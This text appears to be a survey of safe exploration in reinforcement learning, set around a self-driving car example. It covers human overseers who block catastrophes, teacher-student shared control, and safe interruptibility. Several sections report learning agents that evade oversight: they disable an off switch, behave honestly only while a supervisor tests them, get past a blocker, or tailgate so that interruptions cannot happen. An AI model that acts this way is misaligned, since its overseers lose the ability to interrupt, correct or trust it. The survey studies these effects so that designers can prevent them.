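Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning. Attempts at catastrophic actions became rare only when learning stopped, which suggests that the agent had been forgetting. The probability that the trained network assigned to a catastrophic action also kept fluctuating between 0.000000001 and 0.3.

Once the agent learns to avoid a danger, its new experience contains no examples of it. Updates for other situations change the same network weights, and nothing corrects the damage to what the agent learned until it makes the error again. For example, a car that had learned to keep its distance could forget this during weeks of driving on open roads. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place even when the agent seems to have learned to be safe.

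### The cost of watching

The overseer has to watch until the Blocker has enough examples. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

C = t · ρ · N

where t is the average time the overseer needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. The table applies the formula to Pong and to an illustrative car that makes two decisions a second. The days are full days of 24 hours.

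| Case | t | ρ | N | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong, new agent | 0.8 s | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| Pong, agent that already avoids the danger | 0.8 s | 100,000 | 120 | about 110 days |
| The same agent, fastest possible overseer | 0.1 s | 100,000 | 120 | 14 days |
| Car that rarely makes a dangerous choice | 0.5 s | 100,000 | 120 | 69 days |

The overseer has to watch a better agent for longer, because a careful agent produces few examples of danger. At eight hours a day, the 110 days become about 333 working days. That time would yield 120 examples of a very simple error, and more varied dangers would need more examples.

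The agent can also learn to stay away from where the overseer needs to see it. In Space Invaders, blocking the agent from shooting the left barrier made it stay to the left of that barrier, so it rarely went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples under those two would have taken 70 hours. They solved this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right of the screen. A designer could similarly start a car's practice runs at short gaps, at least on a test track.

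They suggest several other ways to save time. An agent that seeks out catastrophes early, perhaps after practice in a simulator, lowers ρ. A Blocker that learns from fewer examples lowers N. The overseer could also rest while the agent is far from any danger or in situations that the Blocker already handles reliably. But the program that decides when to call the overseer must never miss a new kind of danger, so it needs to be almost as reliable as the Blocker.

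For the car, a hand-written rule could do part of this work. The safe-distance formula identifies when the vehicle ahead is too far away to matter, so the overseer would only need to watch for other dangers.

### Dangers that a last-moment interruption can avert

All the catastrophes in the Atari experiments were locally avoidable, meaning that the overseer could prevent them with a last-moment correction. In Pong, the overseer didn't need to play well, only to notice when the paddle was about to enter the forbidden zone and move it up. Saunders and colleagues expect their method to be less useful for dangers such as losing a point, where the decisive mistake may have happened hundreds of frames earlier.

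Braking too late can be either kind of danger. Suppose the car drives at 30 m/s behind a vehicle travelling at a steady 25 m/s. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 2.1 metres before their speeds match. An overseer who takes 0.8 seconds to react can therefore wait until the gap is about 6 metres.

Now suppose the leading vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² when the gap is 35.9 metres. The car can just avoid a collision if it brakes immediately. Any delay makes a collision unavoidable, and if the car holds its speed, it crashes 2.4 seconds later. An overseer who judged danger by the gap would usually be right, but would intervene too late in the emergency that matters most.

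The overseer's reaction time makes this harder. The table shows the gap the car needs when the vehicle ahead starts to brake, if the car accelerates at 2 m/s² until the overseer steps in.

| Overseer's delay | Gap needed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.9 m |
| 0.1 s | 40.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 56.3 m |
| 0.8 s | 68.8 m |
| 1.5 s | 98.9 m |

The safe-distance mask permits every action at a gap of 60 metres, because the program can brake at the next half-second step. With an overseer whose delay is 0.8 seconds, the car would hit the vehicle ahead at 10.3 m/s. To be as safe as the mask, the overseer would have to stop the car from accelerating at gaps below 68.8 metres, before the vehicle ahead has done anything unusual.

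The 0.8-second figure comes from Pong and is not a measured braking reaction time. Saunders and colleagues treat 0.1 seconds as the least time a person could need per observation, and they rule out their method for tasks that are too fast for a person to intervene. Slowing the environment down works for games and some computer tasks, although it can make learning too slow, but it is impossible on a road. It would be sensible to use a formula to control the distance to the vehicle ahead, and a human to catch dangers that develop more slowly or that nobody has written a rule for.

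### When a trained teacher takes over

A trained program can replace the human overseer from the start of training. In the teacher-student framework, the teacher is a trained policy that can already drive the car, and the student is still learning. Both propose an action in every state, and an intervention rule decides which one the car executes. The teacher can therefore step in when the student's action is poor but not catastrophic, which the Blocker cannot do.

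The simplest rule is to intervene whenever the student's actions differ too much from the teacher's, but this prevents the student from becoming better than the teacher. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car behind a slow vehicle. The student tries to overtake, but the teacher's policy is to follow, so the teacher takes over every time and the student never completes the manoeuvre.

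Their method, TS2C (Teacher-Student Shared Control), compares expected returns instead. The teacher takes over if

V(s) − average of Q(s, a) over the student's policy > ε

where V(s) is the expected return if the teacher drives from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the car takes action a first and the teacher drives afterwards. The tolerance ε determines how much worse the student's choice may be. If V(s) is 240, the student's actions average 237 and ε is 5, the student keeps control. If they average 150, the teacher takes over.

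Both values assume that the teacher will drive from the next step on. If the teacher would break off an overtaking manoeuvre, the values do not include the benefit of completing it. The student can still overtake if each step reduces the estimated value by less than ε, so the tolerance matters more for learning new manoeuvres than the example suggests.

The average can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose accelerating would cause a crash with a Q-value of −1,000, and every other action is worth 240. If the student accelerates with probability 0.01, its average is 227.6 and the teacher takes over. If the probability is 0.001, the average is 238.8, which is within the tolerance, so the student keeps control. It would then crash about once in a thousand such steps, or a little over eight minutes of driving.

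Xue and colleagues prove that the return of the teacher and student together satisfies

J(mixed) ≥ J(teacher) − (1 − β)ε/(1 − γ)

where β, between 0 and 1, measures how often the teacher intervenes, with more weight on states where the two policies differ more. With γ = 0.95, ε = 5 and hardly any interventions, the pair could fall short of the teacher by up to 100, compared with a return of about 250 for cruising on an open road. Under the simpler rule, the corresponding limit grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 400 instead of 20.

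A similar result limits the expected number of violations during training to the teacher's own number, plus an allowance that grows with ε and with any extra reward the pair earns. A teacher who commits more violations therefore provides a weaker guarantee. The guarantee is also weaker than that of a safe-distance mask, but it does not require a model of the traffic.

The teacher first drives alone, with random noise added to its actions, and several neural networks learn to estimate its Q-values from this experience. The teacher also takes over when these networks disagree strongly, which suggests that the car is in an unfamiliar situation. The student learns with an off-policy algorithm from all of the car's steps, including those the teacher controlled. It receives a penalty for the step just before each takeover, which encourages it to avoid situations that lead to one.

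Xue and colleagues tested TS2C in the driving simulator MetaDrive, with 100 training scenes, 50 test scenes and teachers of high, medium and low quality. Within 200,000 steps, the student performed about equally well with each teacher. Two earlier methods did much worse with the medium and low teachers and had more crashes and lane departures in training. With the medium teacher, TS2C also got more reward and had fewer of these violations than PPO and SAC, which learned without a teacher. The student learned to overtake slow vehicles, as in the example, and the teacher soon intervened far less often. These results are good for a student with a mediocre teacher, but reducing violations in a simulator is not enough to make the method safe for a car on a road.

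### Weaning the student off the teacher

*Knowledge Transfer from Simple to Complex* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar rule to train a car to change lanes. Its method, S2CD, first trains the teacher in Highway-Env, a simple simulator where driving one kilometre takes fewer than 150 steps. The student then learns in the more realistic CARLA, where the same distance takes nearly 1,500.

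The teacher takes over if the Q-value of its own action exceeds that of the student's action by more than (1 − τ)ε, where ε is 0.5. The factor τ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over training, so the teacher becomes more tolerant. With the published settings, and counting training in rounds of 5,000 steps, the tolerance develops as follows:

| Round | Difference in Q-value that the teacher tolerates |
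| --- | --- |
| 0 | almost 0 |
| 20 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.48 |
| 60 (end of training) | 0.50 |

Zhou and colleagues use the term "weaning" for gradually reducing how often the teacher interrupts. The teacher at first corrects almost any action it rates below its own, but by the end it steps in only when the agent's action is clearly worse.

Each step produces two records for the student to learn from. One contains the action the car executed and the reward it received. The other contains the action the teacher would have taken and a reward that a network predicts for it. PPO limits how much each update can increase an action's probability. S2CD loosens this limit for the teacher's actions and tightens it for the student's. If the student gives its own action a probability of 0.7 and the teacher's 0.1, the usual limit of 20 per cent becomes 36 per cent for the teacher's action and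 4 per cent for the student's. A further term in the training objective pulls the whole student policy towards the teacher's. Both effects fade as τ falls.

The student also receives the teacher's proposed action as input. It can learn to ignore this advice, but the teacher apparently still has to supply it after training.

In the tests, the car had to cover one kilometre of three-lane motorway without a collision. The student succeeded in 94.67 per cent of runs after 300,000 training steps, while PPO without a teacher succeeded in 83.83 per cent after 500,000. A version of TS2C that Zhou and colleagues built on PPO reached 87.83 per cent. The next table shows how much the teacher's quality mattered.

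| Where the teacher trained | Teacher alone | Student trained with this teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highway-Env, 400,000 steps | 91.30% | 94.67% |
| Highway-Env, 200,000 steps | 80.67% | 91.75% |
| CARLA, 400,000 steps | 66.00% | 74.42% |

Every student that was weaned off its teacher outperformed that teacher. The student with the worst teacher still did less well than PPO with no teacher, though PPO had more training steps. A weak teacher can therefore do more harm than good, even if the student surpasses it. Without weaning, the student of the best teacher succeeded in only 80.08 per cent of runs, well below the teacher itself. Collisions stayed rare throughout this student's training, so a designer may have to choose between safer training and a better final policy.

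Even with the full method, about two collisions occurred every 5,000 steps late in training. At 1,500 steps per kilometre, that is more than one every two kilometres, which would be unacceptable outside the CARLA simulator.

The experiment also provides little evidence about braking too late, because the agent chose only between following the vehicle ahead and changing lanes to the left or right. A fixed formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, controlled the speed. In the worked example, this formula, rather than the agent, would make the decision that the teacher is supposed to supervise.

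### Human takeover on real vehicles and robots

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained driving policies in the MetaDrive simulator and on a real unmanned ground vehicle. A person could take control at any moment, using a racing-game steering wheel in the simulator. The person did most of the driving early in training and took over less often as the policy improved.

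The method uses no reward from the environment. Whenever the person takes over, the program assigns a value of 1 to the person's action and −1 to the agent's overridden action. For steps without a takeover, the value is the discount factor γ times the value of what follows, apart from a term that encourages randomness. With γ = 0.95, an action that leads to an overridden action three steps later is worth about −0.86, and one that leads to the person's own action is worth about 0.86. The agent thus learns to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, so the person doesn't have to brake. This helps with dangers that begin several seconds before a crash.

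Without a reward, designers don't have to balance safety, comfort and speed in one number, which is difficult. But nothing trains the agent to drive better than the person who supervises it, whereas a TS2C student can surpass its teacher because it also learns from rewards. Li and colleagues report that the policy learned to drive on the real vehicle within a practical amount of time. This is more relevant to safe exploration than tests of finished policies, because the vehicle was learning as it drove. A person still had to keep the vehicle safe, and human reaction time limits how fast such a vehicle can go.

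Takeovers are also rare compared with ordinary driving, so an algorithm that samples its stored experience evenly seldom trains on them. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes sampling takeovers and other risky moments more often, and adding penalties for violations and takeovers. The extra sampling makes better use of each example but does not shorten the time the overseer spends waiting for one.

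Robotics researchers use human takeover because mistakes waste time and damage hardware. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) describes training a robot hand with 16 independently moving joints, where every failed attempt uses robot time and requires a reset and attention to the hardware. A person takes over before the hand reaches a state it cannot recover from. Many robotics projects that use human takeover build on HIL-SERL, which trains robots with an off-policy algorithm on a mixture of human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections.

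These corrections can be hard to learn from. If a person steps in when a robot is about to drop an object and the task then succeeds, an algorithm that treats all steps alike may credit the robot's error with part of the success. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) attributes this problem to existing methods. The person's own actions may also be poor. *ROVE* (2026) treats human corrections of humanoid robots as mixed in quality because such robots are hard to control remotely. It also cites evidence that a mismatch at takeover can make a robot hand jump.

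Researchers have responded by treating the fact that a person stepped in separately from what the person then did. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method called RLIF gives the agent a negative reward at the start of each takeover, so the correction no longer has to be nearly optimal. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the timing of takeovers to shape the reward and the person's actions to train a small policy that corrects a fixed, previously trained one. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats the person's actions as a reference that guides each update rather than as demonstrations to copy. The separation makes sense for the car because an overseer who brakes much too hard has still identified a real danger.

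Other researchers want to replace most of the overseer's interventions. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a program to detect when a robot's exploration is getting nowhere and steer it back to more promising states. On real manipulation tasks, the program reduced human interventions by 57 per cent and raised the average success rate by 8.6 per cent compared with earlier methods. It was designed to stop wasted effort, so its success is weaker evidence about preventing accidents. Fewer interventions also don't reduce the overseer's work proportionally, because a person who must prevent a rare accident has to keep watching between interventions. *UniIntervene++* uses a program that keeps learning along with the robot and decides when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, but a human can still take over as a last safeguard.

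## What an agent learns from being interrupted

An interruption can prevent a crash, but the agent also learns from it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of two self-driving cars that pick up a dangerous habit from interruptions.

### Two cars on a narrow road

Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind, on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars learn while they drive. They earn a reward for reaching their destination quickly and get a small penalty for driving too close to the vehicle ahead. Without interruptions, they learn to drive fast and keep a large distance.

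However, Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind because he is afraid it would hit him, so Bob's car gets more reward by following closely. Suppose a car gets a reward of 12.5 per step at full speed, Adam's braking lowers the average to 11, and following too closely carries a penalty of 0.5 per step. Tailgating then gives 12 per step, while keeping a safe distance gives 11. If Adam never braked, keeping a safe distance would give 12.5 and be the better choice.

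One day there is snow on the road and Adam needs to slow down, but Bob's car is too close. The interruptions were meant to let Adam react to situations the designers had not planned for, but the cars have learned to drive in a way that prevents these interruptions. Bob's car learned from the interruptions of the car ahead, even though Bob never interrupted his own car. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that a malicious passenger could use the same effect to teach the other car to drive dangerously.

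A mask enforcing a safe-distance rule would have kept Bob's car back regardless of what it had learned. But people mostly act as teachers where no such rule exists, so it matters which learning algorithms adapt to interruptions.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), studied this problem for a single agent. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for going out to 0.5 or less, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

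They describe an interruption with three elements: a function I(s) that is 1 if someone calls for an interruption in state s and 0 otherwise, a policy π_INT that the agent then follows, and a probability θ that the agent obeys the call. The agent's actions then have the probabilities

π_θ(a|s) = θ · I(s) · π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a|s)

where π is the policy the agent is learning. An agent is safely interruptible if π still approaches the best policy for the task without interruptions, for any choice of I and π_INT, while θ rises towards 1. In other words, the agent should learn to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this as one part of corrigibility, which means that an agent helps its operators to correct it instead of resisting them.

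"Safe" here describes what the agent learns, not what it does. The definition assumes that the reward is correct and does not require the learned policy to avoid crashes during training.

Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, while Sarsa, a similar algorithm, is not. Sarsa computes its target from the action the agent executes next, whereas Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate. In the short gap from the earlier Q-learning example, the estimates are 10 for accelerating and 4 for braking, with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent would accelerate, but a teacher brakes instead.

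| Algorithm | Next action used in the target | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | accelerate, which has the highest estimate | 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10 |
| Sarsa | brake, which the car executed | 1 + 0.9 · 4 = 4.6 |
| Safe-Sarsa | accelerate, drawn from the agent's own policy | 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10 |

With Sarsa, the teacher's braking lowers the value of the actions that brought the car to the short gap, so the agent learns to stay back. The teacher has no effect on the target in Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe-Sarsa is safely interruptible, and it differs from Sarsa only in the next action used in the target.

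Their proof that ordinary Sarsa lacks the property uses a task with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. Without interruptions, a bold action that leads to the second state earns 1 per step, for a total discounted value of 2. An interruption in the second state forces the agent to take an action that earns nothing. If the agent obeys at least half the time, the bold policy is worth at most 1.75. A cautious action that keeps the agent in the first state earns 0.9 per step, for a total of 1.8. Sarsa learns the cautious policy, while Q-learning learns the bold one. Sarsa's policy earns more than Q-learning's while the interruptions continue, but less once they stop.

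Sarsa's response looks better for the car, because it leads the agent to keep its distance, but it is harmful for Adam's passenger seat or the warehouse. Safe interruptibility is therefore useful only if the designer doesn't want the agent to adapt to the interruptions.

The proof for Q-learning also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, so θ must stay below 1 during learning. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong propose, the probability of exploring at random and the probability of disobeying an interruption can both be 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. With three actions, the probability that the agent accelerates at random despite the teacher is then 1/(3n). Over 10,000 visits to the same dangerous gap, this adds up to about three accelerations, and the total keeps growing slowly without limit. Smaller constants in the schedule make these accelerations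 rarer but also slow learning. The theorem therefore does not apply to a teacher who must prevent every crash.

### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, put masks, interruptions and damaged hardware into one framework, the modified-action Markov decision process. It adds one element to an ordinary decision process:

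P_A(a | π, s)

P_A is the probability that action a is executed in state s if the agent's policy is π. The "virtual policy" is what the agent would do without interference, and the "empirical policy" is what it actually does. The paper's first example of P_A is a mask. P_A can also depend on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who inspects the network before letting it act.

In an ordinary decision process, the learning algorithms studied have the same goal and can all learn a policy with the highest return. When someone modifies the agent's actions, the algorithms learn different policies because their update rules differ.

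| Algorithm | What it uses to judge an action | Overrides it allows for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | reward plus the highest next estimate | none |
| Virtual Sarsa | reward plus the estimate for an action drawn from the virtual policy | none |
| Empirical Sarsa | reward plus the estimate for the action executed next | future ones only |
| Direct reward maximisation | total reward of the whole policy | all |

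Q-learning updates the estimate for the executed action using the reward and state that followed, which are correct whether the agent or the teacher chose the action. The maximum in the target assumes that the agent can execute the action it values most in the next state. The Q-learning equation does not include P_A, so its solution is the same as without a teacher. Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe-Sarsa, draws its next action from the virtual policy. As that policy becomes less random, the solution to the Virtual Sarsa equation approaches that of Q-learning.

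Empirical Sarsa, which is ordinary Sarsa in this framework, takes the next action from the empirical policy, so its estimates include the effect of later overrides. But the agent still picks the action with the highest estimate as though that action will be executed. A car trained this way would avoid short gaps because the teacher brakes there, but would still try to accelerate when it reached one. Empirical Sarsa also may not settle on any policy, and Langlois and Everitt construct a task where no solution exists.

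Evolution strategies are a form of direct reward maximisation. They try many variants of a policy and keep those that earn the most reward. They compare variants by total reward, without splitting it into steps, so anything that changes the total affects which variants are kept, including an override of the current action.

Whether an algorithm ignores modifications to its actions or adapts to them depends on which next action its update target uses. Leike and colleagues had earlier proposed that off-policy algorithms ignore modifications and on-policy ones adapt to them, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ignores them.

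Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways of avoiding an override. The agent can steer towards states with less oversight, for instance by disabling an off switch. It can also change its policy so that the override is not triggered, for instance by looking harmless to a supervisor who inspects it. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa give the agent no incentive to do either, empirical Sarsa gives it an incentive only for the first, and reward maximisation for both.

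They tested this in a small task with a flawed reward. The agent chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, and in either setting it can complete the task honestly or exploit the flaw. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent receives a reward of −3. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the setting it did not choose. The last column follows from these rules.

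| Policy | Setting chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | honest | exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | reality | honest | honest | 1.8 |

All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the policy shown. The evolution strategy needed far more training data than the others, but it found a policy that behaves well only in the supervisor's test. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable here despite their low reward, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward. Their argument is good as long as the supervisor catches the exploit every time.

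### The off switch and the whisky

They also used two grid worlds from Leike and colleagues, simple maps on which the agent moves from square to square towards a goal. In the first, the agent has to cross a square where it has a 50 per cent chance of being stopped for good, but it can prevent this by first making a detour to a button that disables the off switch. In the second, a bottle of whisky is on the direct path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random move, usually away from the goal, replaces the agent's choice 90 per cent of the time.

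| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

A designer would want "no" in both columns, but no algorithm achieved this. The algorithms that left the switch alone did so because they ignore overrides, which is also why they didn't learn that whisky would make their moves unreliable. The other two learned about both effects. Virtual Sarsa's entry for the off-switch task is less certain than the rest because individual runs fluctuated between the two strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

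The designer can get both results right by choosing which action the program records. Q-learning ignores the change if the program stores the executed action, but accounts for it if the program stores the proposed action, because the change then becomes part of how the world responds. For the car, the program could store the executed action when a teacher brakes, so that the agent doesn't learn to prevent interruptions. If worn brakes deliver only 4 of the 6 m/s² that the agent requested, the program should store the requested 6, so that the agent learns to brake earlier. This solution works only if the designer can tell the two kinds of change apart and each change depends on the agent's action probabilities in the current state, so it would not work for a supervisor who judges the policy as a whole.

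Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point out that ignoring what an agent knows about overrides is generally not the best way for it to earn reward. They also question the causal diagrams that Langlois and Everitt use to infer incentives, because one diagram can have several interpretations that lead to different conclusions. The method is reliable only if the rules governing the rest of the system don't depend on one another. This weakens the general claims about incentives but doesn't affect the convergence proofs or the experiments, which don't rely on the diagrams.

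### What this means for masks

Langlois and Everitt ran no experiments with masks, but their results suggest how a masked agent will behave. Q-learning would take the mask into account if its target takes the maximum over only the permitted actions, but not if it takes the maximum over all actions.

However, the proof that Q-learning ignores modifications requires, like Orseau and Armstrong's, that the agent keep trying every action in every state, and a strict mask prevents this. An agent with the unrestricted target therefore ignores the mask without learning what the mask protects against. Its policy is likely to be poor with the mask and dangerous without it. With the restricted target, the agent only needs to try the permitted actions, which a strict mask allows.

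Langlois and Everitt's analysis does not settle how policy-gradient methods behave, though many of the driving agents in the earlier experiments used them. With a mask, the correct gradient improves the masked policy, so these methods should take the mask into account. Their response to interruptions is less clear, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy search can be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, on a task with three actions that earn 1, 0 and −1. The override tended to execute actions to which the policy gave low probability. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best action and earned −0.46 on average, while the evolution strategy mostly proposed the worst one and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its proposals between the two better actions and earned −0.54, less than any other algorithm.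 No real teacher behaves like this override, but the result shows that a designer can't assume that PPO will respond to a teacher as Q-learning does.

### A remedy for several learners

Q-learning alone does not solve the problem of Adam and Bob. If each car learns only about its own actions, the other car is part of its surroundings, and so are that car's interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they choose the same number. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second agent prefers 1 and explores with probability ε. When the first agent plays 0, its chance of a reward is

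Pr(reward) = (ε/2) · (1 − θ)

With ε = 0.2, this chance is 10 per cent without interruptions and 1 per cent if the second agent obeys 90 per cent of interruptions. The first agent's estimate of the value of playing 0 therefore depends on how often someone interrupts the second agent.

"Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" replaces Orseau and Armstrong's definition with dynamic safe interruptibility, which does not require the agents to reach an optimal policy, since several agents learning at once often never do. The new definition requires that agents still explore enough when they are interrupted. It also requires that, given the current value estimates, the state and the action, an update does not depend on θ, the probability that a triggered interruption takes effect. Q-learning agents meet this second condition if they observe one another's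 actions and learn a value for each combination of actions. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents, and ten cars with three actions each have 59,049.

For cars that learn separately, the remedy is to send every car a signal after each step indicating whether any car was interrupted. The program then deletes the interrupted steps from every car's training data. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the remaining steps have the same probabilities as they would without interruptions. However, the method discards more data as the number of cars grows. If teachers interrupt each car independently in 5 per cent of steps, two cars keep 90 per cent of their experience, while 20 cars keep only 36 per cent.

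The proof assumes that, given the state and actions, whether an interruption happens doesn't depend on the outcome of the step. If the program deleted every step that led to a near miss, the agent would learn that near misses are impossible. Adam's case is similar if he brakes because of something the car's sensors don't detect, such as ice.

The remedy would also remove information that Bob's car needs. Without the steps in which Adam braked, the car would no longer gain by tailgating, but it would have no data on how the car ahead behaves when its passenger brakes hard. The safe-distance formula provides that information without the car having to learn it from experience, so the remedy and the mask would work better together than either would alone.

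All these proofs cover only agents that keep a separate table entry for each state and action. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and warn that a network might learn too much from the states that interruptions push the agent into.

### Tests with deep networks

Recent experiments with neural networks mostly study safety filters. They test how well an agent performs with its filter and what happens without it, rather than whether the agent is safely interruptible.

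Adapting to a filter helps the agent while the filter is in place. *FAITH* (2026) trains PPO together with a learned filter. In one test, the researchers stopped PPO from learning from the consequences of the filter's corrections, and its return fell because it did not adapt to the filter. Safety also dropped slightly, possibly because the agent proposed more unsafe actions, making it harder to train a good filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and operation so that robots learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

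Oh and colleagues prove that a policy can reach the best safe performance without taking the filter into account, which seems to conflict with the earlier result. But their agent trains in an environment where the filter corrects every action, so its experience includes the effects of the corrections, even though it receives no separate information about them. The two results are compatible if what matters is whether the agent experiences the corrections during training.

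Corrections often become rarer as the agent learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained a car to drift around bends. Early in training, the filter heavily changed the planned path, but episodes still ended early because the car strayed too far from its path. Later, the agent proposed smoother paths that needed little correction. The evidence for this decline is three example episodes, and a designer can't infer from a low number of corrections how the car would drive without the filter.

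*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trained three simulated agents with a safety filter to reach their goals among four obstacles, then removed the filter. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision after the removal. IQL is an off-policy algorithm that avoids relying on actions missing from its data. "Distilled" agents also learned to imitate a controller whose actions the filter had corrected.

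| Agent | 3 agents, as in training | 16 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC, distilled | 0% | 13.0% |
| IQL, distilled | 0% | 7.0% |

SAC had come to depend on the filter almost completely. The researchers attribute this to action aliasing, in which the filter turns different proposals into the same executed action, so the agent can't learn which of them was safe. IQL did much better in the familiar setting, but it also failed with 16 agents because the training data contained no crowded near-collisions. The choice of algorithm can thus reduce an agent's reliance on a filter, but it doesn't provide the experience the agent missed because of the filter. Imitation helped with both problems, but a collision rate of 7 per cent would still be far too high on a road.

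Interruptions can also cause harm unrelated to rewards, by disrupting an agent's memory. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated drones whose networks remember earlier observations. While a pilot or a safety system steered, the network kept updating its memory with observations from manoeuvres it had not chosen. When it regained control, its memory held less usable information about the task, and the drone was more likely to collide. The network's poor first actions then led to unfamiliar observations, which prolonged the problem.

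Conrad and colleagues tried three networks that receive information about the interruption, for instance through a separate memory. The best one cut collisions after interruptions by 74 per cent compared with an ordinary network with memory, and matched it when there were no interruptions. Both results are relative and come from a simplified simulation in which one drone flies at constant speed in two dimensions. The car in the worked example avoids this problem because its state contains the gap and both speeds, so its network needs no memory. A car that has to remember a cyclist hidden behind a parked van could have the same problem after a teacher returns control.

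### Choosing between an agent that adapts and one that does not

An agent that ignores its teacher has no reason to prevent interruptions. But if the teacher stops every dangerous action, the agent never finds out why those actions are dangerous. It may go on proposing them, in which case the teacher has to keep supervising for as long as the agent drives.

An agent can adapt to its teacher in several ways. It may make fewer dangerous proposals, for example by keeping its distance so that nobody has to brake, which is what the designer wants. It may rely on the teacher, as SAC relied on its filter, and drive up to the vehicle ahead because something else will stop it in time. Or it may find situations in which the teacher fails to act. Bob's car did this by following too closely, and Langlois and Everitt count the agent that eventually got past the Blocker in Road Runner as another case.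 A penalty for each intervention discourages reliance, but it also gives the agent an incentive to prevent interventions by any available means.

The agent should adapt to a mask based on the safe-distance formula. The mask depends only on the gap, the speeds and the braking values, so the agent cannot switch it off and can face fewer restrictions only by driving so that more actions are safe. The designer should therefore use the restricted target.

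An algorithm that ignores interruptions, such as Q-learning that records the executed action, is more useful when the teacher is human, because a person can be afraid, tired or looking elsewhere. With such an algorithm, the designer must plan for permanent supervision by a person or a Blocker. If the teacher must eventually leave, the designer should first test the agent without the teacher in a simulator, including in crowded or sudden situations that the teacher had kept out of the training data.
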